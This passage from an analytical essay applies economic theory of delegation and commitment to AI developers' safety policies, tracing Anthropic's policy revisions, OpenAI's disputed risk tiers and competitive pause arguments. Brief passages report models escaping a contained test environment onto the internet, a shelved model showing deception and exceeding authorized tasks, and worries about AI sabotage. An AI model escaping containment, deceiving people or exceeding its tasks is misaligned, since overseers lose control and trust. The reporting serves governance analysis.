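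Oh and Garfinkel compare a rigid rule, constant money growth, with full discretion. The rigid rule is better if the central bank's temptation is large compared with how much its private forecast varies. They also mention a looser rule that fixes only the average over several periods. A developer might similarly commit to holding back one model in five and choose which one. It would hold back the models it values least, which are the dangerous ones in the ordinary case and the safe ones in the reversed case. In either case, it could announce a worthless model and count that toward the quota.

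### How high to set a minimum

The AI equivalent of an inflation cap is a minimum level of safeguards for every model, which the developer is free to exceed. The theory comes from work on delegation that Bengt Holmström began in 1977. One party, the principal, limits a decision and lets a better-informed party with different goals choose within those limits, with no payments between them. Here the public sets the limits, so it is the principal, whereas the developer is the principal in the rest of the analysis.

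In the earlier cheap-talk example, the developer wanted a level of safeguards 0.1 below what the public wanted. Here the gap is 0.2. The right level can still be anywhere from 0 to 1, and losses are still squared. A level of 0 is what the public would want for the safest model, and it still includes some protection.

With full discretion, the developer always falls short by 0.2, so the public loses 0.2² = 0.040. (If levels below 0 were impossible, the loss would be 0.035.) If the public imposes one fixed level on every model, the best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Discretion is better here because ignoring the developer's knowledge would hurt the public more than the developer's bias does.

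A minimum does better than either. If the minimum is m, the developer chooses exactly m whenever the right level is below m + 0.2, and otherwise chooses as it would without a minimum. For the models it affects, the minimum works like a fixed level, so it should equal their average right level. A minimum of 0.2 affects models whose right levels run from 0 to 0.4, and their average is 0.2. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao 2023) gives the general condition for a cap, and the condition for a minimum is its mirror image. The 40 percent of models affected add about 0.005 to the public's average loss, and the other 60 percent add 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024, for a total of 0.029.

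The same calculation for other gaps between the two sides gives these losses:

| Gap | Full discretion | Best minimum | One fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The best minimum equals the gap. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 and binds for every model, so the developer's discretion has no value. For small gaps, setting a minimum is much better than listening to the developer and then deciding. With a gap of 0.1, the public would lose 0.031 under the two credible messages in the cheap-talk example, but only 0.009 under the best minimum.

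The public doesn't need to know the gap precisely. If the gap is 0.2 but the public sets the minimum at 0.1 or 0.3, its loss is still only about 0.031 or 0.032. Mistakes in setting a release fee do more harm once the fee falls outside its workable range.

But the minimum improves safeguards only on the safer models. A model that needs safeguards of 0.9 still gets 0.7, as it would with no rule. The public can't fix this by demanding more from developers that report higher risk, because those developers would then report lower risk. It could raise the minimum for everyone, though this would overprotect safe models. It should do so if a shortfall on a dangerous model does far more damage than the squared loss implies, which seems likely for catastrophic risks.

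The calculation also assumes that the developer wants stricter safeguards on more dangerous models, just not as strict as the public wants. If the developer instead wanted the weakest safeguards on the most dangerous models, any freedom to choose would work against the public, and one fixed level for all models would be best.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) derives a similar rule for people who are tempted to spend too much but can't predict what they will need. The rule requires a minimum amount of saving and leaves the rest to the person. Without a minimum, the biggest spenders would spend more than their earlier selves would have wanted in any circumstances, so allowing them that flexibility has no benefit to weigh against temptation. The same reasoning applies to a developer's safeguards if they are weaker than the public would want on even the safest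 model.

Amador and colleagues concluded that the best arrangement always includes a minimum, and they found conditions under which it consists only of a minimum. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the results and showed that the best arrangement can also include money burning, which means imposing a loss on someone without benefiting anyone. In AI, this might be a long compulsory wait before the release of any model with light safeguards.

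A strict minimum can also discourage testing. Ball and Gao study an agent that must make an effort to learn the facts. If the rules leave it little choice, it has little to gain from knowing more. When the bias is small, the best rules forbid extreme choices and those near what the agent would pick if it had learned nothing. With a gap of 0.2, a developer that hadn't tested its model would choose safeguards of 0.3. If the rules banned everything from 0.25 to 0.35, for example, it would have to guess between lighter and stricter safeguards, and would have more reason to find out which the model needed. But a regulator may struggle to explain why 0.2 and 0.4 are both acceptable when 0.3 isn't.

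### Minimums that outsiders can see

An inflation cap works partly because everyone can look up the inflation rate. No comparable figure exists for the safeguards on an AI model. If outsiders can't observe a minimum safeguard, they can't check whether the developer has kept to it, just as they can't check a promise about hidden risk.

Some safeguards are fairly easy to check from outside. A developer might promise to wait 30 days between announcing a model and releasing it, to keep the weights unpublished, or to verify the identity of every customer who uses it for biology. Anyone can count the days, notice the weights on a download site, or try to open an account under a false name. In the running example, the developer's reputation can withstand a temptation of up to 72 if outsiders are certain to notice a breach, compared with 4 at a detection rate of 5.6 percent. With certain detection,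 the promise may hold without a contract or a regulator. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) finds that threshold rules roughly like these can also emerge from repeated dealings, and are the best arrangement when the two sides' interests are close.

These visible measures aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. A waiting period doesn't by itself make a model safer, and a determined attacker may get past an identity check. Protection against theft of the weights is much more important for some dangers, but outsiders can't inspect it without access to the company's systems, and the company has good reason not to publish the details. They also can't see how hard the company's testers worked, so a promise of a minimum number of testing hours would be no easier to check.

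## How developers have kept, rewritten and disputed their commitments

Between 2023 and 2026, the leading AI developers rewrote their safety policies many times, and critics accused them of breaking some of their promises. The theory predicts that outsiders will notice a rewritten rule, because the rule is public, and a breach of a promise to do something visible, such as publish an assessment. If a developer releases a model that it privately considers too dangerous, outsiders will see only the release. If it holds a model back, they will usually hear about it only from the developer, and they won't know how much the developer gave up. We should therefore expect the public record to consist mostly of revisions and missing paperwork, whether or not anything worse has happened.

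### Eight revisions of Anthropic's policy

The history of Anthropic's policy is unusually well documented because the company publishes each version with a list of changes. By July 2026, it had revised the policy eight times.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Makes the testing rules more general; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
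| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits that threshold in two; drops a promise to define future tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the unilateral pause; adds Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the company's oversight trust a say in outside reviews |
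| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again |

When Anthropic reported its first-year lapses in October 2024, it also relaxed some of the rules it had failed to meet. Version 2.0 extended the deadline for repeating tests from three months to six, and replaced a sixfold safety margin with a requirement to make informal estimates. Anthropic said that the short deadline had led its teams to test more often but less well, and that the science couldn't yet support a precise margin. Both explanations are plausible, but a developer that merely found the rules inconvenient could have given the same ones, and an outsider who has never run the tests can't easily tell the difference.

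Anthropic described version 2.1 as a set of "minor updates", but on 31 March 2025 it also dropped a promise about timing. Anthropic's safeguards come in numbered AI Safety Levels, and it had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped the promise about seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with Level 3 protections. It said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all of its thresholds whenever it moved up a level.

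The next change, version 2.2, came even closer to the release. It took effect on 14 May, and Claude Opus 4 came out on 22 May. The Level 3 security standard defines which attackers Anthropic should be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Until then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

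Anthropic argued that the main biological and chemical danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the model's safeguards for anyone who uses it, than through theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. For AI that automates research, its concern was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

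This is a reasonable argument about where to spend effort, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier. By mid-May, Anthropic must have known a great deal about the new model and the state of its security, while outsiders saw an amended footnote that the company called a "minor revision". The text doesn't show whether Anthropic had found a flaw in its standard or had realized it couldn't meet the standard in time.

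### The pause that version 3.0 dropped

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still began by describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 removed that language. The main reason Anthropic gave was that if one developer paused alone, less careful rivals might set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was changing the rule before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment.

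Williams and Freund report a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This is the incentive problem from the worked example, and Anthropic itself described it.

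Anthropic's solution follows the logic of the same example, because a developer loses much less by reporting high risk if it can release the model anyway. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can publish a finding that the overall risk is unacceptably high and still proceed. The public may get better information, but that information doesn't stop a release unless somebody else acts on it. If a government started to block releases because of what Anthropic reported, Anthropic would again be tempted to understate the risk.

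Version 3.0 did not lower any safeguards already in place, and Anthropic still promised to maintain its Level 3 protections whatever other companies did. But the new version turned a more demanding level of security, designed to stop governments from stealing the weights, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones and explaining why it had decided to go ahead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misaligned models as numbered claims and lists ways the case could fail, such as models having stronger covert abilities than the company believes. Outsiders can look for weak steps in an argument like this, which they couldn't do with a bare statement that risks were acceptable, but they still have to take most of the evidence on trust.

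Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They worried mainly that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. The promise had raised the reputational stakes, since breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Admitting high risk in a Risk Report and justifying the release anyway won't have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

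But Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also point out that the old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, and that version 2.0 had widened this clause. If Anthropic wasn't going to pause, it could either invoke the clause when the time came, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk, or drop the promise openly. Williams and Freund preferred that it drop the promise, but they would have liked more unconditional promises in exchange, such as minimum staffing or investment for the new safety goals.

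Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was better to announce the change than to break the promise quietly later. He still called the change a broken promise, because people had relied on the earlier version. His best evidence is what Anthropic's employees had said about the policy. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had told a critic that the conditions under which it would pause were "very clear". Hubinger also cited the promise to define the next level's tests in advance, which version 2.1 later dropped. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company.

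Habryka's account depends on his memory of private conversations, but Hubinger's comments are in writing. Hubinger maintains that he was saying only that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never move. He had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on whether this would happen, and by April 2026 the probability stood at about zero.

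This matters in the economist's terms because a developer can benefit from a promise before anyone tests it. In the running example, the developer earns its 8 because the public believes the promise and lets it operate. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic benefited in a similar way, since its policy helped persuade critics to accept its work and people to take jobs there. If a developer can collect the benefits of a promise for two years and then withdraw it, the promise is worth much less to those who relied on it, even if the policy allowed for revision. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes a July 2024 forecast by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

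### A threshold that Anthropic redefined and then declared met

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research changed several times as models approached it. From March 2025, the lower of its two levels was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached that level, the company would have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

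Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and the duty attached to it. The remaining threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough, since twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Version 3.4 added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it was trying to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which had proved hard to define.

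In November Anthropic declared the threshold met, though these changes alone might have suggested it never would. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement through the company's share-offering filings. In an earlier version of its prospectus, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said in the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

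The prospectus is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than a blog post would be, because investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic also made the declaration before it had released a model that required it. But the declaration committed the company to less than it once would have. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and reports with outside review. Meeting the threshold requires a delay only in circumstances that depend on competitors.

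Anthropic has met some of its new goals early. In February it set a goal for 1 January 2027: to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, but it had committed to a date and a measurable standard, so outsiders would at least have noticed if the date had passed without a result.

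### OpenAI's critical rating and its missing risk tiers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, having judged its own safeguards sufficient. The company appears to have followed its procedure, but outsiders can conclude little from this, because it is hard to imagine what breach they could have seen, short of a release with no safeguards at all.

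The clearest allegation against OpenAI concerns a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to comply with a California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

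In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September assigned no tiers. OpenAI had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says includes no assessment of loss of control. That omission is awkward for OpenAI because it had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a contained test environment and got onto the internet. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, argued that companies can choose their own rules but must then follow them.

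OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. That explains why it used the older framework, but not why the tiers are missing. The allegation remains unproven, however, and OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them.

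The Midas Project could see that the tier was missing by reading the system card, without knowing how dangerous Astra was. The omission isn't evidence that the model was unsafe, and because OpenAI would have assigned the tier itself, publishing one wouldn't have proved the model safe. If OpenAI had published tier one while privately believing the model belonged in tier three, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about.

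### Models that developers held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI knew this from its own tests, while outsiders had only the company's explanation and press reports. OpenAI seems to have put an internal standard ahead of a launch date, which critics who regard such standards as mere publicity would not have predicted.

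Holding the model back was a fairly easy test of restraint, though. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so this looks like the ordinary case, where the dangerous model is worth less to its developer. OpenAI may have given up little, especially as it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that behaved perfectly for customers but was dangerous because of what it could do for them. Astra was closer to this, and OpenAI released it after adding safeguards.

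Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. The company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

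Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Investors don't seem to have expected this delay to be ruinous. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have expected customers and governments to reward caution. If so, the delay was in the company's interest, which would be good for the public but would make the delay less useful for telling a careful developer from a careless one. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself, but six weeks is short by that standard.

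The old promise didn't require the delay either. Version 3.1 had stated that Anthropic could pause whenever it saw fit, and the company appears to have used that freedom here. The delay is evidence of what the company's leaders wanted to do in November 2026, but weaker evidence of what they would do if they wanted to go ahead and only a written rule forbade it. Outsiders also can't check whether training would otherwise have started in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish a policy on the pace of its research, which might eventually supply such a written rule.

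### What scoring studies can measure

Several groups have tried to assess developers' commitments systematically rather than case by case. In July 2026, the public radio station WBUR covered one such effort, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five of the companies also answered a survey. The experts graded the areas they knew best and weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

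On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The study found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic received the highest grade for its framework, a B−. This weakens reputation as a safeguard, because although outsiders saw the retreat immediately, anyone who wanted to punish Anthropic by switching to a competitor would have had to choose one with a lower grade.

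The grades depend partly on the judges' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever controls they need. The finding about pause pledges is less open to this criticism, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. A bigger limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that it can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume it is true.

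Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked only at the written policies, but in much more detail. In December 2025, their team at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators in its own grading of frameworks, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

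Stelling and colleagues found that most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". All of the companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. A company can hardly break a promise to consider something, so vague wording leaves outsiders fewer breaches to detect but doesn't improve anyone's conduct. The study also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell sensible adaptation from retreat without a list of changes. An unfortunate side effect of Anthropic's detailed changelog is that it makes the company's retreats easier to find than those of companies that explain less.

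Neither study tests whether companies did what they had promised. The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House starting in July 2023 allow a partial test because some called for specific actions. Seven companies signed first, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page, summarizes an August 2025 study of all 16. Scores ranged from 17 to 83 percent and averaged 53 percent, with the first seven companies averaging 69 percent and the next eight 44.6 percent.

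Companies scored lowest in the areas outsiders could see least. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have good security but keep quiet about it, which it has some reason to do. Outsiders can't distinguish such a company from one with no security worth disclosing.

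## Promises that depend on what rivals do

The developer in the running example has so far had no competitors, so it earned 0 when it held a model back. Suppose instead that whenever the developer holds a model back, it loses 3 because a rival takes some of its customers.

Holding a high-risk model now leaves the developer with −3, while releasing it still earns 4, so the gain from breaking the promise rises from 4 to 7. With a low-risk model, the gain from releasing rises from 10 to 13. The promise therefore holds only if the release fee is between 7 and 13. This range is as wide as before, but a fee of 5, which used to work, no longer deters the developer from releasing a high-risk model. A government would have to keep adjusting the fee as competition changed.

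Competition can also turn the ordinary case into the reversed one. The developer may lose more customers by holding a high-risk model if customers want the dangerous capability and a rival offers it. If holding a high-risk model costs more than 9, and holding a low-risk one still costs 3, the developer gains more from releasing the high-risk model than the low-risk one. Any fee large enough to stop the release of the high-risk model would then also stop the release of the low-risk one.

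The effect on reputation is milder. A developer that loses the public's trust can't release anything, so it now also loses customers to its rival in every later round. It loses 10.4 instead of 8 in each round without trust, and the detection rate needed to keep it honest rises only from 5.6 to about 7.5 percent.

### The argument against pausing alone

Rivals also affect how much good a hold does. Suppose a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway with probability one half, and a second dangerous model adds no harm. The public loses 60 if the developer releases its model and still expects to lose 30 if it holds, so the hold saves only 30.

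That is still much more than the 7 the developer loses by holding. But with four such rivals, each deciding independently, the chance that none of them releases is 1 in 16. The hold then saves the public only 3.75, less than the developer loses.

This is essentially the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. The company adds that responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research. If that is right, such a pause could leave the public worse off, and a developer could sincerely believe that it would.

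But all five developers can make the same argument, and each may be right about what the other four will do. If they all act on it, all five release and the public loses 60 for certain. If all five held back, the public would lose nothing, and each developer would give up at most 4, because none would lose customers to another. The argument therefore supports pausing together at least as strongly as going ahead.

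Such a promise also depends on a guess about rivals, and the developer gains from guessing that they are reckless. With a single rival, the public gains more from a hold than the developer loses, unless the rival's chance of releasing is above 88 percent. Outsiders can't easily check whether the true chance is 50 percent or 95 percent. The developer's own choice can also change that chance, because a release may push rivals to hurry, while a public hold may give a government the evidence it needs to stop them. Even if a rival is certain to release in six months, a hold leaves six months to prepare.

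Anthropic's policy makes this argument somewhat harder for the company to use. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish what it knows about those rivals and how much the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve its Risk Reports, but when this argument plays a major role, the board and the company's oversight trust must approve them too. The board and trust can question the company's view of its rivals, although they will probably get much of their information from the company.

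### Anthropic's three promises about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy replaces the unconditional pause with three commitments that depend on what other developers do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
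| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as far as it can tell, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

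Each promise depends on something rivals know better than Anthropic does: how close they are to a breakthrough, how good their safety case is, or how well a safeguard works. Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to determine whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

To show that Anthropic had broken one of the first two promises, outsiders would need to learn two hidden facts, that its model lacked a strong safety case and that Anthropic had the required evidence about its rivals. If they had an independent 20 percent chance of learning each, they could prove a breach only 4 percent of the time. That is too low to protect the promise in the reputation example, where a 20 percent chance would be enough.

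The wording also lets Anthropic go ahead when the evidence is unclear. If Anthropic thinks it is 70 percent likely to have a long lead, it probably doesn't have "clear evidence" of one, so the first promise doesn't apply. A promise to delay unless it had clear evidence that a rival was close would make delay the default. Under the current wording, a developer that doesn't look closely at its rivals will seldom have to delay.

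The promises do not cover the most worrying case, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. One such competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise, however careful the others are. Anthropic could still choose to pause, but it has not committed to doing so.

Rivals may also respond to the promises. A company that is far behind could slow Anthropic down by proving how far behind it is. But a company that needs investors may prefer to exaggerate its progress, which would free Anthropic to continue.

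### Promising to hold if the other side does

Two developers could instead tie their promises directly to each other. Suppose both have built a high-risk model. If only one releases, it gets 4 and the other gets −3, as before. If both hold, neither takes the other's customers, and both get 0. If both release, a price war and public anger leave each with −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by releasing whatever the other does, so both release even though both would be better off if both held.

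*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates a way out with a divorcing couple in the same position. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching to a tough one, because the other's lawyer would then turn aggressive.

Conditional promises can easily contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than its action. A developer might sign a contract to withhold its model if its rival has signed the same contract, and to release it otherwise.

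In any two-player game with a finite number of options, commitments that depend on what the other player does can provably support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. Players remain free not to commit. The result extends to more players if they can coordinate to punish anyone who deviates.

So both developers can hold in the example. But suppose each would get 1 instead of −1 if both released. Either developer could then secure 1 by releasing, so no such contract could persuade them to hold and get 0. Conditional promises can resolve a conflict between developers, but the public isn't a party to the contract, so its loss of 60 doesn't affect what they agree to.

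The theorem also assumes that everyone knows the payoffs, that each side's commitment can depend on the other's, and that the commitments are binding. Forges (2013), *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, allows for private information and finds that the outcome must then be incentive-compatible as well. This brings back the original problem, because if two developers agree that whoever has a high-risk model will hold it back, each still has a reason to report that its risk is low.

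*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies games in which players can set conditions for disclosing verifiable evidence. In its example, two countries are close to war over territory, and one doesn't know how strong the other's army is. A strong country would like to prove its strength to get a better offer, but inspectors would also discover its army's weak point, so it keeps them out, and war can follow. With conditional disclosure, it lets the inspectors in only if the other country has bound itself to make an acceptable offer and not to attack the weak point. The agreed actions depend on verified facts, so the country can't lie about its strength.

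AI developers have a similar problem, since records that prove how dangerous a model is may also show a rival how to build one. In an earlier version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) point out that if the country could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, ordinary disclosure would be enough. Finding ways to separate safety evidence from trade secrets may therefore be more useful than designing elaborate contracts.

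DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how computer programs could carry out such commitments by simulating one another. To keep the simulations from running forever, each program sometimes cooperates unconditionally. If it does so 1 percent of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game. But they conclude that neither today's institutions nor AI systems are transparent enough, or able to commit firmly enough, to meet the theorem's assumptions. Rivals can't inspect a company to confirm that it will follow its published policy.

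### A race with optional promises

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study a simpler kind of agreement. In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize that takes about 100 rounds of work to reach. In the main version, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and avoids the cost of precautions, but it may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers tend to copy strategies that do well.

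Without agreements or punishments, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. If it is below 33 percent, unsafe work spreads and gives the developers more in total. If it is above 78 percent, safe work spreads and is also better for them. In between, unsafe work spreads even though the developers would do better if everyone worked safely.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers agree in advance to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both join. If a developer joins and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution can slow it down. Nobody punishes a developer that openly refuses to join.

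In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers make the promise, keep it and punish those that break it. They also work unsafely against any developer that refuses to promise, so refusing brings no advantage. At low risk, developers that refuse to promise do best, whereas a rule that punished all unsafe work could suppress unsafe work even at that level. At high risk, most developers work safely without an agreement. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive.

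This is encouraging for voluntary agreements, but the model leaves out the two main difficulties with AI. In the model, developers can see when a partner has cheated, so there is no hidden risk, and a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. A one-in-three chance of disaster can look acceptable there because nobody outside the race suffers from it.

### What a shared verifier would add

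An outside body with access to every leading developer could supply the information these agreements depend on. It could tell Anthropic whether a competitor was close to a highly capable model, or whether all such competitors had good safety cases, without revealing how any of them built their models. It could also tell the public when one of Anthropic's conditions applied. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

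Scher and Thiergart examine what such a body could check in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They focus on agreements between countries but note that many of the methods would also work within one. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. They could also compare a developer's records of how it used its chips with the total computing time available, and rerun some of the recorded work to check that the records were accurate. If inspectors knew about all the chips, large training runs would be hard to hide, so these checks would help show who was in the lead.

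Checking how dangerous a rival's model is would be harder. Secure hardware could help confirm that the tested model is the one the developer uses, while keeping its details private. But the test may miss a dangerous ability, and then everyone would get the same wrong answer. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the technical methods needed years of further work, though physical access could often substitute for them. They also expected interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for a wide range of claims.

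### When restraint looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law. Kalai and colleagues' examples show why conditional promises raise antitrust concerns. If every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, none can win customers by charging less, and all may end up charging what a monopolist would. A promise to slow down if rivals do could similarly reduce competition on the quality of AI models.

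In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei wrote that developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, as *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) recounts. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't intend to wait for a waiver. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

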